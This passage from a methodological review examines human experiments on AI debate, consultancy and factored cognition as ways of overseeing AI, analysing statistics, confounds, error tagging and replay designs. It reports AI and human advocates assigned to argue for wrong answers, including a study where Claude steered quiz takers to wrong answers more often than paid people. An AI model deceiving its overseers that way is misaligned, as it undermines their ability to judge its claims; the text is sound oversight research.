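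### What changed between the projects

| | One-turn study | Two-turn study | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive debaters |
| Exchange | Two separate arguments | Arguments and one reply to each | As many rounds as the judge wanted, 2.7 on average |
| Judge can ask questions | No | No | Yes |
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Five minutes | Quotations only |
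| Judges | 194 online workers | Best 16 of 32 freelancers | Same pool as the debaters |
| Comparison condition | Same quotations without arguments | Same quotations without arguments | Consultancy |
| Effect of debate | About 2 to 5 points worse | 2.6 points worse, not significant | 10 points better |

Michael and colleagues mention the open-ended length, the judge's questions and the larger gap in expertise as possible reasons for their better result. They also sampled the questions slightly differently and warn against comparing the accuracies directly. Two other differences, the skill of the debaters and the comparison condition, look at least as important but are missing from their list.

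The choice of comparison condition could by itself explain much of the contrast. Debaters help a judge both by finding evidence and by arguing about it. In the studies by Parrish and colleagues, the comparison group also received the evidence, so only the arguments could make a difference. Measured against the story alone, the one-turn debates would have shown a gain of 1 to 5 points. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate might be lying, and had no condition in which judges read the debaters' quotations without the arguments. Debate could therefore beat consultancy even if the arguments add nothing to well-chosen quotations.

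Later evidence makes some of the other differences less likely explanations. Judges in Khan and colleagues' static debates reached 88% accuracy after three fixed rounds in which they could not ask questions, so debate over a hidden story can work without open-ended length or questions from the judge. The effects of debater skill, story access and judge quality remain confounded. To separate the first two, an experimenter could have competitive debaters write two-turn arguments for judges with five minutes' access to the story, and have freelance writers debate over hidden stories.

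### How much of the gap debate closed

Applying performance gap recovered to the results of Michael and colleagues requires a floor and a ceiling. A judge who knows nothing about the story should be right half the time, so the natural floor is 50%. The ceiling is lower than 100% because some answers in the key are doubtful. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the official answer was really correct. They called it completely arguable in 10% of cases and probably or definitely wrong in 3%. Counting each arguable answer as a coin toss, Michael and colleagues estimated that a fully informed judge would score about 92.5%. The share of the gap closed is then

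debate: (84 − 50) / (92.5 − 50) = 80%
consultancy: (74 − 50) / (92.5 − 50) = 56%.

Both assumptions are open to doubt. The debaters could sometimes guess which answer the question writer had intended even when they disagreed with it, so the true ceiling may be higher. The floor may be higher too, since a judge who feels completely unsure can still guess better than chance. In Khan and colleagues' study, people who saw no arguments scored 60% on similar questions.

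| Floor | Ceiling | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 80% | 56% |
| 50% | 100% | 68% | 48% |
| 60% | 92.5% | 74% | 43% |

Debate necessarily closes more of the gap than consultancy under every set of assumptions, because both conditions share the same floor and ceiling. The estimate that debate closes 80% of the gap is much less certain than the finding that it did better than consultancy.

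### Human and AI advocates as a test of direction

Judges' accuracy with today's debaters is weak evidence of how accurate they will be when AI systems argue better than any person. It is more useful to measure whether accuracy rises or falls as the advocates improve. If debate works as its designers hope, more skilled debaters should help the judge, because each exposes more of the other's mistakes. In consultancy, no opponent exposes the consultant's mistakes, so a more skilled consultant may deceive more judges.

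Michael and colleagues could make this comparison because they also used GPT-4 as an advocate, and it debated less well than the humans. On a five-point scale, judges gave it 1.6 for how well it answered its opponent's arguments, while human debaters got 2.5. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

| Advocates | Debate | Consultancy |
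|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (less skilled) | 78% of 87 | 80% of 76 |
| People (more skilled) | 84% of 154 | 74% of 96 |

With more skilled debaters and consultants, accuracy rose by 6 points in debate and fell by 6 in consultancy. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell from 87% with GPT-4 to 60% with people. When the consultant argued for the right answer, it rose from 74% to about 88%, assuming that human consultants argued each side equally often. Overall accuracy in consultancy fell because lying improved more than honest persuasion did.

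The trend is in the hoped-for direction but is weak evidence. The margins of error are about 10 points on the change in debate and 13 on the change in consultancy, so either could be chance. Even the combined contrast of 12 points has a margin of about 16. The comparison also covers only two levels of skill, so it cannot show what happens above the higher one. People also differ from GPT-4 in more than skill. Developers had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest, which probably handicapped it most when it had to lie. Carro and colleagues worried about the same handicap in a newer model. They required each debater to keep to a consistent general position because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards agreement.

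Khan and colleagues tested many more levels of skill, because they could make an AI debater more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one a model rated best. They too found that as skill increased, accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy, but they measured both trends with AI judges. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael noted that the AI judge in their consultancies believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which exaggerates the harm a persuasive consultant does. He added that in later work with a better calibrated AI judge, debate was the only protocol in which stronger advocates significantly improved accuracy.

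The ranking of people above AI systems as liars is also out of date. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a two-option quiz while chatting with a persuader, who was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant paid a bonus for success. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% of the time when a person did. Claude was also slightly better at steering them to right answers (88.6%, against 85.1%).

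This is essentially consultancy, and it adds another data point to the direction test. On average across honest and dishonest attempts, quiz takers were right about 71% of the time with Claude and 75% with people. Accuracy was again lower with the more persuasive advocate, which this time was the AI. The human persuaders were ordinary online participants, so the result doesn't show that Claude would have out-argued a university debate team. But experimenters who now use people as stand-ins for highly persuasive AI systems should check that those people are more persuasive than current AI systems.

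### Assigning blame for the errors

Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged the likely causes. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies. The table gives the most common tags as counts.

| Tag | Debates (of 24) | Consultancies (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side used the evidence poorly | 11 (46%) | 5 (20%) |
| Judge missed a clear honest argument | 9 (38%) | 5 (20%) |
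| Liar exploited the judge's false intuition | 7 (29%) | 6 (24%) |
| Judge stopped after one round | 6 (25%) | 2 (8%) |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent | 5 (21%) | 0 |
| Judge misread the question | 4 (17%) | 1 (4%) |
| Bad question | 3 (13%) | 1 (4%) |
| Judge could not extract key evidence from the liar | Not applicable | 13 (52%) |

Michael and colleagues concluded from the first row that accuracy could rise as debaters become more skilled. If better evidence had reversed all 11 verdicts, accuracy would have been 91% instead of 84%. They also acknowledged that more skilled honest debaters would probably face more skilled liars.

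The tags are useful for generating hypotheses, but they can't show how much each cause contributed. A debate could have several tags, and the 24 debates have 58 between them. Poor evidence and inattentive judges might have affected 20 different debates, or all nine debates with an inattentive judge might also have had poor evidence. In the second case, it is unclear whether a more attentive judge would have been enough. The sample is also small. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 65% for poor evidence (46% of debates) and from about 21% to 57% for inattentive judges (38%), so we can't tell which cause was more common.

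Some tags also reflect an opinion about who was responsible. Michael and colleagues list the failure to extract key evidence among the judge's errors, but elsewhere attribute the same 52% to consultants who hid the evidence. One could equally blame the consultancy protocol, which has no opponent to reveal what the consultant leaves out. Similarly, a judge who stops after one round has made a mistake, but Michael and colleagues suggest a rule requiring a second round, which would prevent it.

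Hindsight is a more serious problem. The taggers knew that each verdict was wrong, and anyone who looks for a missed quotation in a long story will often find one. Without the same search in the debates that went well, we don't know whether missed evidence had anything to do with failure. Judges were right in about 130 debates. If honest debaters also used the evidence poorly in 40% of those (52 debates), then 11 of the 63 debates with poor evidence failed (17%), compared with 13 of the other 91 (14%), and using evidence better would hardly have mattered. If the figure for successful debates was only 10%, the failure rates would be 46% with poor evidence and 10% without, and poor evidence would look like a major cause, even though the error table would be the same.

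The table also omits the liar's mistakes. In any of the 130 successful debates, the liar may have missed a winning argument, but nobody looked for one. Michael and colleagues explained that such arguments are hard to find because a reader would have to invent a better lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater would have refuted it. Analyzing only the failed verdicts therefore tends to show how accuracy could have been higher, but not how it could have been lower.

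### Blind double tagging

A better procedure would mix failed debates with successful ones and remove the verdict, the judge's probabilities and any comments that reveal the judge's leanings. Taggers would still need to read the story and would usually work out which answer was correct, but they would not know whether the debate had failed. For each debater, including the liar, they would record whether a clearly better argument was available and, if so, write that argument down. The experimenter would then compare how often each fault appeared in failed and successful debates.

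The judge's faults need a separate stage because taggers cannot identify them without the judge's reasoning. Judges could explain their verdicts before learning the answer, and a second pair of taggers could assess those explanations.

Two people should tag each debate independently, as the raters in the two-turn study did. Their ratings of the same question differed by an average of 1.3 to 1.8 points out of 10, about as much as or more than the gap between the average arguments for correct and incorrect answers. Raw agreement on yes-or-no tags can be misleading. If two taggers each mark 40% of debates as having an inattentive judge, they will agree on 52% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is

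(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the raters agree on 70% of debates, and chance alone would produce 52% agreement, kappa is 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. Their agreement is only a little more than a third of the way from chance to perfect, which is too low to support a detailed division of blame.

Michael and colleagues collected data that could help with the comparison. After every debate, the debaters rated how effectively each side had used the evidence available in the story. However, they already knew the result, and winning or losing may have affected how they rated their own efforts.

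### Replaying a debate with one role replaced

Tagging can only suggest causes, which an experimenter can test by running a failed debate again with one participant replaced. If trained judges reach the right verdict from the same transcript, the original judge was at least partly responsible. If only a stronger honest debater makes a difference, the weakness was in how the honest side was argued.

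The replay needs a control in which ordinary judges read the original transcript, because some debates fail partly by chance. If every debate had the same 84% chance of a correct verdict, fresh judges of the same ability would get 84% of the failed ones right, and any replacement would appear to help greatly even if it had no effect. There is some evidence that chance matters in practice. When Michael and colleagues ran several debates on the same question, the outcomes varied about as much as they did across all questions, so failures were apparently not confined to a few impossible questions.

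In the following invented example, ten new judges read each version of each failed debate.

| Version | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Original transcript, ordinary judges | 50% |
| Original transcript, highly trained judges | 56% |
| Stronger honest debater, ordinary judges | 80% |
| Both debaters stronger, ordinary judges | 62% |

Half of the failures disappear when a different ordinary judge reads the same debate. Training the judges adds 6 points, while a stronger honest debater adds 30, which would confirm that weak advocacy was the main problem. But the 30-point gain falls to 12 when the dishonest debater improves too. A study that replaced only the honest debater would overestimate how well debate works between two equally capable AI systems.

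In the nearest existing experiment, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found that rhetorical manipulation shifts verdicts by 8.6 points. In debates about detective stories, they had a model rewrite one side's arguments and rebuttal with a tactic such as extra length or jargon, and left the other side's text unchanged. The rewritten side was correct in some versions and incorrect in others, which separates the effect of the tactic from the effect of being right.

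However, the opponent's side was left unchanged and never answered the new text. If the rewritten speech uses legal terms to disguise a weak point, nobody objects, and the tactic may look more effective than it would be in a live debate. Only 30% of the judges identified the rewritten side, and they were less likely to choose it (48%, against 63% of the others). An opponent who pointed out the tactic might have reduced its effect, though the judges who identified the rewritten side may also have differed from the others in other ways.

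In a replay, therefore, everyone who speaks after the replaced turn should be able to respond to it. Running such replays with people is expensive, and people may remember the first debate, so both the control and the altered versions need new participants. Replays are easy with AI debaters because an experimenter can restart the same model from any point in the transcript as often as necessary.

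The speaking order should stay the same in every version. In the detective debates, judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each of the four stories had a fixed order, so the stories themselves may explain the difference. But an order effect even half that size could be mistaken for a difference in debating skill.

Experimenters should also replay the successful debates, with a stronger liar in place of the original one. This shows where the original liar missed a chance to win, which the error table leaves out, and it is a first step towards experiments that search for a dishonest strategy no honest debater can beat. If judges still reach the right verdict in most of the replays, the original accuracy did not depend on weak lying. If accuracy drops from 84% to 60%, the original result mostly measured how well those particular liars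 could argue.

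## Repeated measures and crossed designs

A replay shows the same debate to different people. An experimenter can also question the same person twice, or have one person work under several protocols. In a within-subject design, the experimenter measures each participant under more than one condition and compares that participant's results across conditions.

Whether a verdict is right depends on the judge, the question, the protocol, the judge's experience so far and luck. Repeating or crossing some of these factors makes the protocol's effect easier to see.

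| Design | What it removes from the comparison | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after: the judge answers the same question twice | Differences between judges and between questions | Anything else that changes between the two answers |
| Crossover: each judge uses both protocols, in balanced order | Differences between judges, and on average question difficulty and practice | Habits carried from one protocol to the next |
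| Factorial: each protocol meets judges of high and low ability | Nothing by itself, but it shows whether the protocol's effect depends on ability | Other differences between able and less able judges, unless the experimenter creates the difference by training people at random |

### Asking before and after

The judge answers a question and states a confidence level, then goes through the protocol and answers again. Only judges who change their answer affect the result. Of the 92 judges in Carro and colleagues' main debate condition, 19 switched from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong, a net gain of 15 correct answers, or 16.3 percentage points. McNemar's test, the usual test for such data, measures how likely a split as uneven as 19 to 4 would be if switches in both directions were equally common.

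The test can't show what caused the switches. People may correct a misreading when they see the question again, or guess differently the second time. Another possible cause is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones, because luck helped make them unusual. In the earlier screening example with 40 equally able judges, the ten lowest scorers would average about 48% by bad luck and 60% on new questions. If an experimenter gave those ten a useless training course in between, their average would still rise by about 12 points.

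The remedy for regression to the mean is a control group that answers twice, with something irrelevant to read in between. Measuring people more than once at the start also helps. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, a paper on pain trials, recommends this along with stratified randomisation, in which researchers group people by their starting scores and then randomly assign each group's members to treatments. An oversight experiment could do the same with a short pretest.

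### Giving each judge both protocols

In a crossover, half of the judges start with one protocol and half with the other, and then they swap. Judges should not see the same questions twice, so the experimenter needs two sets of questions. If question difficulty has a standard deviation of 20 points, the average difficulties of two random sets of 20 questions will typically differ by about 6 points.

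The smallest balanced schedule takes four judges. In the last column, debate is truly 8 points better than consultancy, the second set is 6 points harder than the first, and practice adds 4 points in the second session.

| Judge | First session | Second session | Debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Debate, set 1 | Consultancy, set 2 | 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 |
| Ben | Debate, set 2 | Consultancy, set 1 | 8 − 6 − 4 = −2 |
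| Carla | Consultancy, set 1 | Debate, set 2 | 8 − 6 + 4 = 6 |
| Dev | Consultancy, set 2 | Debate, set 1 | 8 + 6 + 4 = 18 |

None of the four gives the right answer alone, but their average is exactly 8. A real study would randomly assign many judges to each row, because a result from four people would mostly reflect luck.

According to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, a crossover trial can in theory match the precision of a trial with separate groups using half as many participants or fewer. Part of that saving comes from measuring everybody twice. The gain from removing differences between judges is smaller when outcomes are either right or wrong. Suppose 40 judges give 40 verdicts each, with accuracy around 75% and a standard deviation of 6 points between judges. The standard error of the difference between protocols is about 2.9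 points if each judge uses one protocol, and 2.2 points if each judge splits the 40 verdicts evenly between both. With only two or three verdicts per judge, the crossover gains little precision because chance causes most of the variation in judges' scores.

### What goes wrong, and the remedies

| Problem | Effect on the comparison | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | The later protocol looks better | Train judges in both protocols first, and balance the order |
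| Fatigue | The later protocol looks worse | Keep sessions short, put them on different days, and balance the order |
| Carry-over | A habit from the first protocol changes how judges use the second | Discard the first verdicts after the switch, or use separate groups |
| Leakage | Arguments about one question give away the answer to another on the same text | Give each judge only one question per text |
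| Anchoring | Judges defend their first answer, so the protocol seems to change little | Add a group that answers only at the end, or ask a related question afterwards |

Balancing the order does not remove the bias from carry-over if carry-over is stronger in one direction. Suppose Ana and Ben learn to demand quotations while judging debates, which raises their later accuracy in consultancy by 6 points, while Carla and Dev learn nothing in consultancy that helps them judge debates. Ana's difference falls to 4 and Ben's to −8, and the average falls from 8 to 5. The experimenter would then underestimate the benefit of debate, because judging debates first improved Ana and Ben's accuracy in consultancy.

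In medicine, the standard remedy for carry-over is a washout period without treatment. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* recommends crossovers only for treatments whose effects disappear soon after they stop. A judge who has learned to demand quotations will probably still do so a week later, so a crossover is a poor way to test training, and a break between protocols helps more with fatigue than with habits. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* describes an alternative, the analytic washout, in which researchers disregard the first outcomes after each switch. This works for a habit that fades over a few trials, but the experimenter has to guess how many. Researchers can also compare the protocols using only the first session, which carry-over can't affect. That comparison is less precise, but a large disagreement with the full result may indicate carry-over.

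Researchers can prevent leakage most easily when they plan the questions. In the New York University study, Michael and colleagues let each person judge only one question about any story, because a quotation from one debate might have given away the answer in the next. Carro and colleagues avoided the problem entirely by giving each judge a single session, but this meant they could not compare the same judge across protocols.

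Asking judges for an answer before the debate can affect the debaters as well as the judges. Michael and colleagues showed the debaters the judge's current probabilities, so the debaters could adapt their arguments to what the judge believed. Carro and colleagues did not show their debaters the judges' first answers. In one condition, they also asked a different question on the same topic after the debate, so that judges had no earlier answer to defend. The 89 judges in that condition were right 50.6% of the time on the first question and 58.4% on the second. But the second question may have been easier, and 58.4% was not significantly above chance.

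### Crossing protocol with ability

Irving and Askell's threshold idea predicts that debate makes good judges better and poor judges worse. Testing this requires judges of different abilities under both debate and a comparison protocol. Experimenters can measure ability beforehand on separate questions, but able judges may also be more motivated or better educated, and those differences could explain the result. Training a random half of the judges avoids this problem, but it tests whether this particular training makes debate more useful, which is a slightly different question.

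The analysis uses log-odds. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so 80% accuracy means odds of 4, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁D + b₂A + b₃(D × A) + judge + question.

Here p is the probability of a correct verdict, D is 1 for debate and 0 for the comparison, and A is the judge's ability in standard deviations from the average. The judge term allows for judges who do better or worse than their measured ability predicts, and the question term for some questions being harder than others. Without these terms, the model treats repeated verdicts from the same judge, or on the same question, as independent evidence, which makes its estimates look more certain than they are.

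Debate changes the log-odds by b₁ + b₃A for a judge of ability A, which is b₁ for an average judge (A = 0). The coefficient b₃ measures how much this effect increases with each unit of ability. If b₃ is positive, debate helps only judges whose ability is above −b₁/b₃. The following invented example uses b₀ = 0.6, b₁ = 0.4, b₂ = 0.3 and b₃ = 0.5.

| Judge's ability | Comparison | Debate |
|---|---|---|
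| Two standard deviations below average | 50% | 35% |
| Average | 65% | 73% |
| Two standard deviations above average | 77% | 93% |

Debate helps judges whose ability is above −0.8 and harms those below it. A positive b₃ alone does not establish the threshold idea, though. If b₁ were 2 instead of 0.4, the crossing point would be four standard deviations below average, so debate would help practically every judge, but able judges more. The model also assumes that the effect changes steadily with ability, so it could miss a sharp threshold or a flat stretch at the bottom like the one Engels and colleagues describe.

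Floors and ceilings can make an interaction appear in the data when there is none in the model. Suppose debate adds 1 to everyone's log-odds. A judge at 50% rises to 73%, a gain of 23 points, while a judge at 90% rises to 96%, a gain of 6. Someone who compares percentage points will conclude that debate mainly helps weak judges, even though b₃ is zero.

Guessing has the opposite effect. On two-option questions, a judge who can't follow the arguments scores about 50% under any protocol. Suppose a weak judge can work out 5% of the answers under the comparison and a stronger judge 50%, and both guess the rest. If debate adds 1 to the log-odds of working out an answer, the weak judge's accuracy rises from 52.5% to 56%, and the stronger judge's from 75% to 87%. In the ordinary model, these are increases of about 0.15 and 0.76 in the log-odds of a correct answer, so b₃ comes out positive and looks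 like evidence for a threshold. A model that allows for guessing would correct this, but the usual version doesn't let accuracy fall below 50%, so it rules out the harm to weak judges that the threshold idea predicts.

The best protection against floor and ceiling effects is to choose questions on which every group scores well above chance and well below 100%, and to publish each group's accuracy under each protocol. These effects can't turn a benefit into harm, so they are unlikely to explain a reversal, where weak judges do worse under debate than under the comparison protocol and strong judges do better. However, detecting any interaction usually takes far more data than detecting an average effect.

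### Prior beliefs in place of ability

The human study in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* crossed the protocol with belief instead of ability. Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The judges marked claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, as true or false before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. Each protocol produced 448 usable sessions.

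| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate's final advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges (significant) and 4.7 points among sceptics (not significant). Testing whether debate helps mainstream judges more requires a model with belief, protocol and their product. In that model, the estimated effect of debate on the odds of a correct verdict was 1.55 times as large for mainstream judges as for sceptics (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 2.74, p = 0.13), so the true effect could be equal in both groups or somewhat larger among sceptics. The two groups gained almost the same amount under debate, so the difference in debate's advantage comes from their results under consultancy.

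The statistical model had a term for each judge but none for each claim. The sessions covered at most 121 claims, so many verdicts were about the same claims, and a few claims on which debate worked unusually well could have influenced the result. The interval is probably too narrow when applied to new claims.

A more serious problem is that Rahman and colleagues did not balance the order of the two protocols. All 68 judges did consultancy first. The researchers then picked 51 for debate, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more carefully selected. Their first answers were less than 2 points more accurate than the consultancy judges' first answers, so they did not know much more about the claims. But thoughtful people may learn more from any set of arguments.

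General practice at the task favours whichever protocol comes second, so it can't explain why debate also won by 10 points in the New York University study, where debate came first. Selection remains a possible explanation for Rahman and colleagues' result. A simple reanalysis could compare each judge's results under the two protocols, using only the 51 judges who did both, which would remove most of any selection effect. The order would still be unbalanced, but the 17 judges who did only consultancy would no longer lower consultancy's average.

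### Did debate beat consultancy?

Carro and colleagues concluded that debate improves accuracy but consultancy does not. Accuracy rose significantly in the debate group, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while the change from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 people who questioned a consultant was not significant (p = 1.0). Each test compares one group's accuracy before and after, so neither tests whether debate improves accuracy more than consultancy does.

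Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, explain why this matters. Their main example is a trial of an "anti-ageing" cream, in which wrinkles improved significantly with the cream (p = 0.013) but not with a placebo (p = 0.11). The press reported that the cream worked, although the difference between the groups was not significant. If two treatments have the same effect, and each group's test has probability P of detecting it, the probability that exactly one test is significant is

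2P(1 − P).

If two treatments work equally well and each has probability P of showing a significant result, the chance that only one does so reaches 50% when P is one half. A valid test would find a false difference only 5% of the time. In 10,000 simulated trials of equally effective treatments with P at 75%, Bland and Altman found one significant and one non-significant result in 37% of trials.

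The consultancy result is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 17 points to a gain of about 12, and the interval for debate runs from a gain of about 7 to about 26. A gain of 10 points falls within both intervals.

Carro and colleagues describe two tests for comparing protocols: Fisher's exact test on final answers and the Mann–Whitney test on each person's change. They report neither result for debate against consultancy with human judges. Their only Mann–Whitney results for human judges compare those who started with low confidence to those who started with high confidence, and none was significant (all p > 0.15). The published numbers are detailed enough to work out the missing comparisons. In the debate group, 38 people were right at first and 53 at the end. In the consultancy group, 41 were right at first and 39 at the end, after 16 switched to the right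 answer and 18 to the wrong one.

| Comparison of debate with consultancy | Debate's advantage | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 9 points | 0.25 |
| Change from first to final answer (Mann–Whitney) | 19 points | 0.04 |
| Final answers, comparing people whose first answers were equally right or wrong | 12 points | 0.08 |

None of these p-values is corrected for the number of tests in the study. When Carro and colleagues made such a correction, the p-value for the debate group's gain rose from about 0.003 to 0.028, so a value of 0.04 would not remain significant after a similar correction.

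The three estimates differ because the debate group started 10 points lower. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* describes the same situation with a group of acupuncture patients who happen to start with poor scores. Comparing final scores underestimates the treatment effect because the group started behind, while comparing changes overestimates it because some recovery would have happened anyway. Comparing final scores while adjusting for starting scores, as the third row does, addresses both problems. *Does Exercise Improve Cognitive Performance?* reports that methodologists generally agree on this adjustment when researchers assign people to groups at random. Carro and colleagues describe random assignment to questions within each topic, but they do not describe random assignment to protocols. They also paid the debate group more per hour on average (£16.93,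 against £11.48), so even the adjusted estimate may reflect other differences between the groups.

The low start was probably partly bad luck. Across all human conditions, first answers were right 48.5% of the time. Two other groups also read a debate and judged it alone, before a group discussion. They started at 52% and 50% and gained 11 and 4 points, so the group that started lowest gained most. All 324 debate readers together gained about 10 points, which is probably a better estimate of the improvement after a debate than the first group's 16.

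There is little sign that debate's advantage over consultancy depended on judges' initial beliefs. Debate judges who began with a mistaken view of the general topic finished 10 points ahead of consultancy judges with the same kind of belief, and those who began with the correct view finished 12 points ahead. Accuracy rose by 24 points after a debate in the mistaken group, compared with 9 points in the correct group, but the mistaken group started at only 20% and had much more room to improve.

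### Keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones

Before-and-after data can also show where a protocol's advantage comes from. The table groups judges by whether their first answer was right, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Study and protocol | Right at first, still right at the end | Wrong at first, right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 85% of 283 | 45% of 165 |
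| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 69% of 275 | 46% of 173 |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 89% of 38 | 35% of 54 |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 56% of 41 | 41% of 39 |

In both studies, debate corrected wrong answers no more often than consultancy did. Debate's advantage came entirely from people who started with the right answer and kept it. Rahman and colleagues noticed part of this pattern and reported that mainstream judges abandoned correct answers less often in debate.

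The design of consultancy may explain the pattern. A judge who follows the consultant will end up near 50% accuracy, whatever the judge's first answer was. This lowers the accuracy of judges who started right and raises that of judges who started wrong. In a debate, one side always defends the judge's first answer, which makes that answer easier to keep.

But debate did more than make judges stubborn, because judges who clung to their first answers regardless of the arguments would keep right and wrong ones equally often. In Carro and colleagues' debates, judges kept 89% of their right answers and 65% of their wrong ones, while in consultancy they kept 56% and 59%. Some of the gap in debate could come from what the judges already knew, since people may hold right answers more firmly than wrong ones even without reading any arguments. A group that answered twice without seeing them would show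 how much.

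## Locating errors in amplification experiments

Amplification splits a question into smaller ones, which produces a written record of each helper's question, the text they saw and the answer they gave. An experimenter can use this record to trace a wrong final answer to the step that caused it. Debates leave less evidence, so when one leads a judge from a right answer to a wrong one, the cause is often hard to identify.

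Suppose again that somebody wants the largest risks in a hundred-page design document and gives each helper one chapter.

| Fault | In the example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad split | A risk arises only from chapters 2 and 7 together, so no helper can see it | Supply correct answers to every sub-question and have experts combine them. If they still fail, the split left something out |
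| Bad sub-answer | The helper with chapter 4 misses a risk described there | Have an expert answer the same sub-question from the same chapter |
| Bad combination | The helpers report every risk, but the person who combines their answers ranks the risks wrongly | Have an expert combine the same answers |

A bad sub-answer may still mean either that the helper was careless or that nobody could have answered correctly from that chapter alone. This is the original ambiguity on a smaller scale, but an expert can redo a single step in minutes.

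### Ought's experiments with short contributions

Ought, a research non-profit, ran early human experiments on factored cognition, its term for solving a hard problem through small, self-contained tasks. In a progress update, Ought (2018) described seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 participants each, mostly on reading questions from the SAT, a US university admissions test. Participants usually had 90 seconds for each contribution. They solved only a few of the questions, but an hour was short for this work, because a question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when split up. Ought also concluded that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and came to prefer limiting how many characters they could read and write, which still forces people to split the work but doesn't penalise slow readers.

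Ought also tried programming in relay. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe an experiment in which 103 volunteers worked on mathematical programming puzzles for ten minutes each, then passed their notes and code to the next person. They solved 4 of the 40 puzzles. They spent 48 hours in total, or about 72 minutes per puzzle, while one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Many of the relays therefore stopped before one programmer working alone would have finished.

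The longest relay had 41 players and failed at least partly because of one faulty line of code. Writing that line looks like worker error, but the format made the mistake hard to correct, because ten minutes was too short to find a bug in a long program. One participant recalled that reading the notes sometimes took the whole ten minutes, and that progress was easiest when an earlier player had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

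Ought acknowledged that the players' skill varied widely and that some could not have solved the puzzles even alone, so it was hard to tell whether decomposition caused the failures. Having each player attempt similar puzzles alone would have provided a baseline. Ought instead moved to regular teams, whose members could gain experience and learn to trust each other's code.

For the reading questions, Ought introduced "oracles", people with unlimited time and full background information who answered some sub-questions directly. Oracles save time on the parts that decomposition can clearly handle. They can also help locate errors. If oracles answer every sub-question and the final answer is still wrong, the error is in how the question was split or how the sub-answers were combined. If the final answer becomes right, the error was in the original sub-answers, but we still don't know whether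 a careful helper with limited information could have done better.

By 2019, Ought had switched from producing answers to evaluating them. *What we do and why* (2019) describes judges who could read at most 650 characters and had to choose between two answers about a music review, one from an honest expert and one from a malicious one. A judge could ask up to six questions, and another judge then had to choose between the experts' answers to each, which created a tree of questions. One tree involved 22 people over more than two months and produced no verdict. Ought also concluded that several people should do each step, because even skilled participants occasionally misread a question or text.

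### Evaluating arguments one step at a time

Ought (2020) then tested a simpler format with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert who had read a review wrote a claim about it, which could be true or false, and argued for the claim with several subclaims supported by quotations. Another expert added opposing quotations. Each judge saw only one step, either from quotations to a subclaim or from subclaims to the main claim, and estimated how likely the conclusion was to be true. The procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed.

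The analysis covered 49 arguments with an average of 4.2 steps. With the most favourable settings, 69% of the verdicts were right. The procedure accepted only one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. People who saw only the claims did no better than chance.

However, Ought chose those settings after seeing the results. The settings determined how to merge the judgements from one step and how high the merged figure had to be. Three other settings gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55% on the same judgements, so the choice of settings alone could change the result by more than 10 percentage points. Because the record contains every judgement, researchers can compare settings without new participants, as long as they choose the settings using some arguments and test them on others.

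To find the causes of error, the researchers examined 21 wrong verdicts under one setting.

| Error | Main causes, which can overlap |
|---|---|
| Accepted a false claim (9 arguments) | Judges overlooked missing evidence (8); a single step was too complex (8) |
| Rejected a true claim (12 arguments) | Experts made mistakes in writing the claim or argument (8); the evidence was too indirect for a small argument (6) |

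For seven of the nine false claims, Ought listed both something the judges had missed and a step that was too complex. The record therefore showed where the argument had failed, but not whether the cause was weak judges or a bad decomposition.

Two of the claims show why it matters what a careful reader could have concluded. One was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that the politics were the reason, and a careful judge could have noticed this gap. The other was that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotations used the words "kids" and "brats" for them. The full review made clear that they were adults, but this was hard to show in a short quotation. An expert with only the same quotations might well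 have made the same mistake, so here the fault was in the information limit.

### AI critiques and decomposed programs

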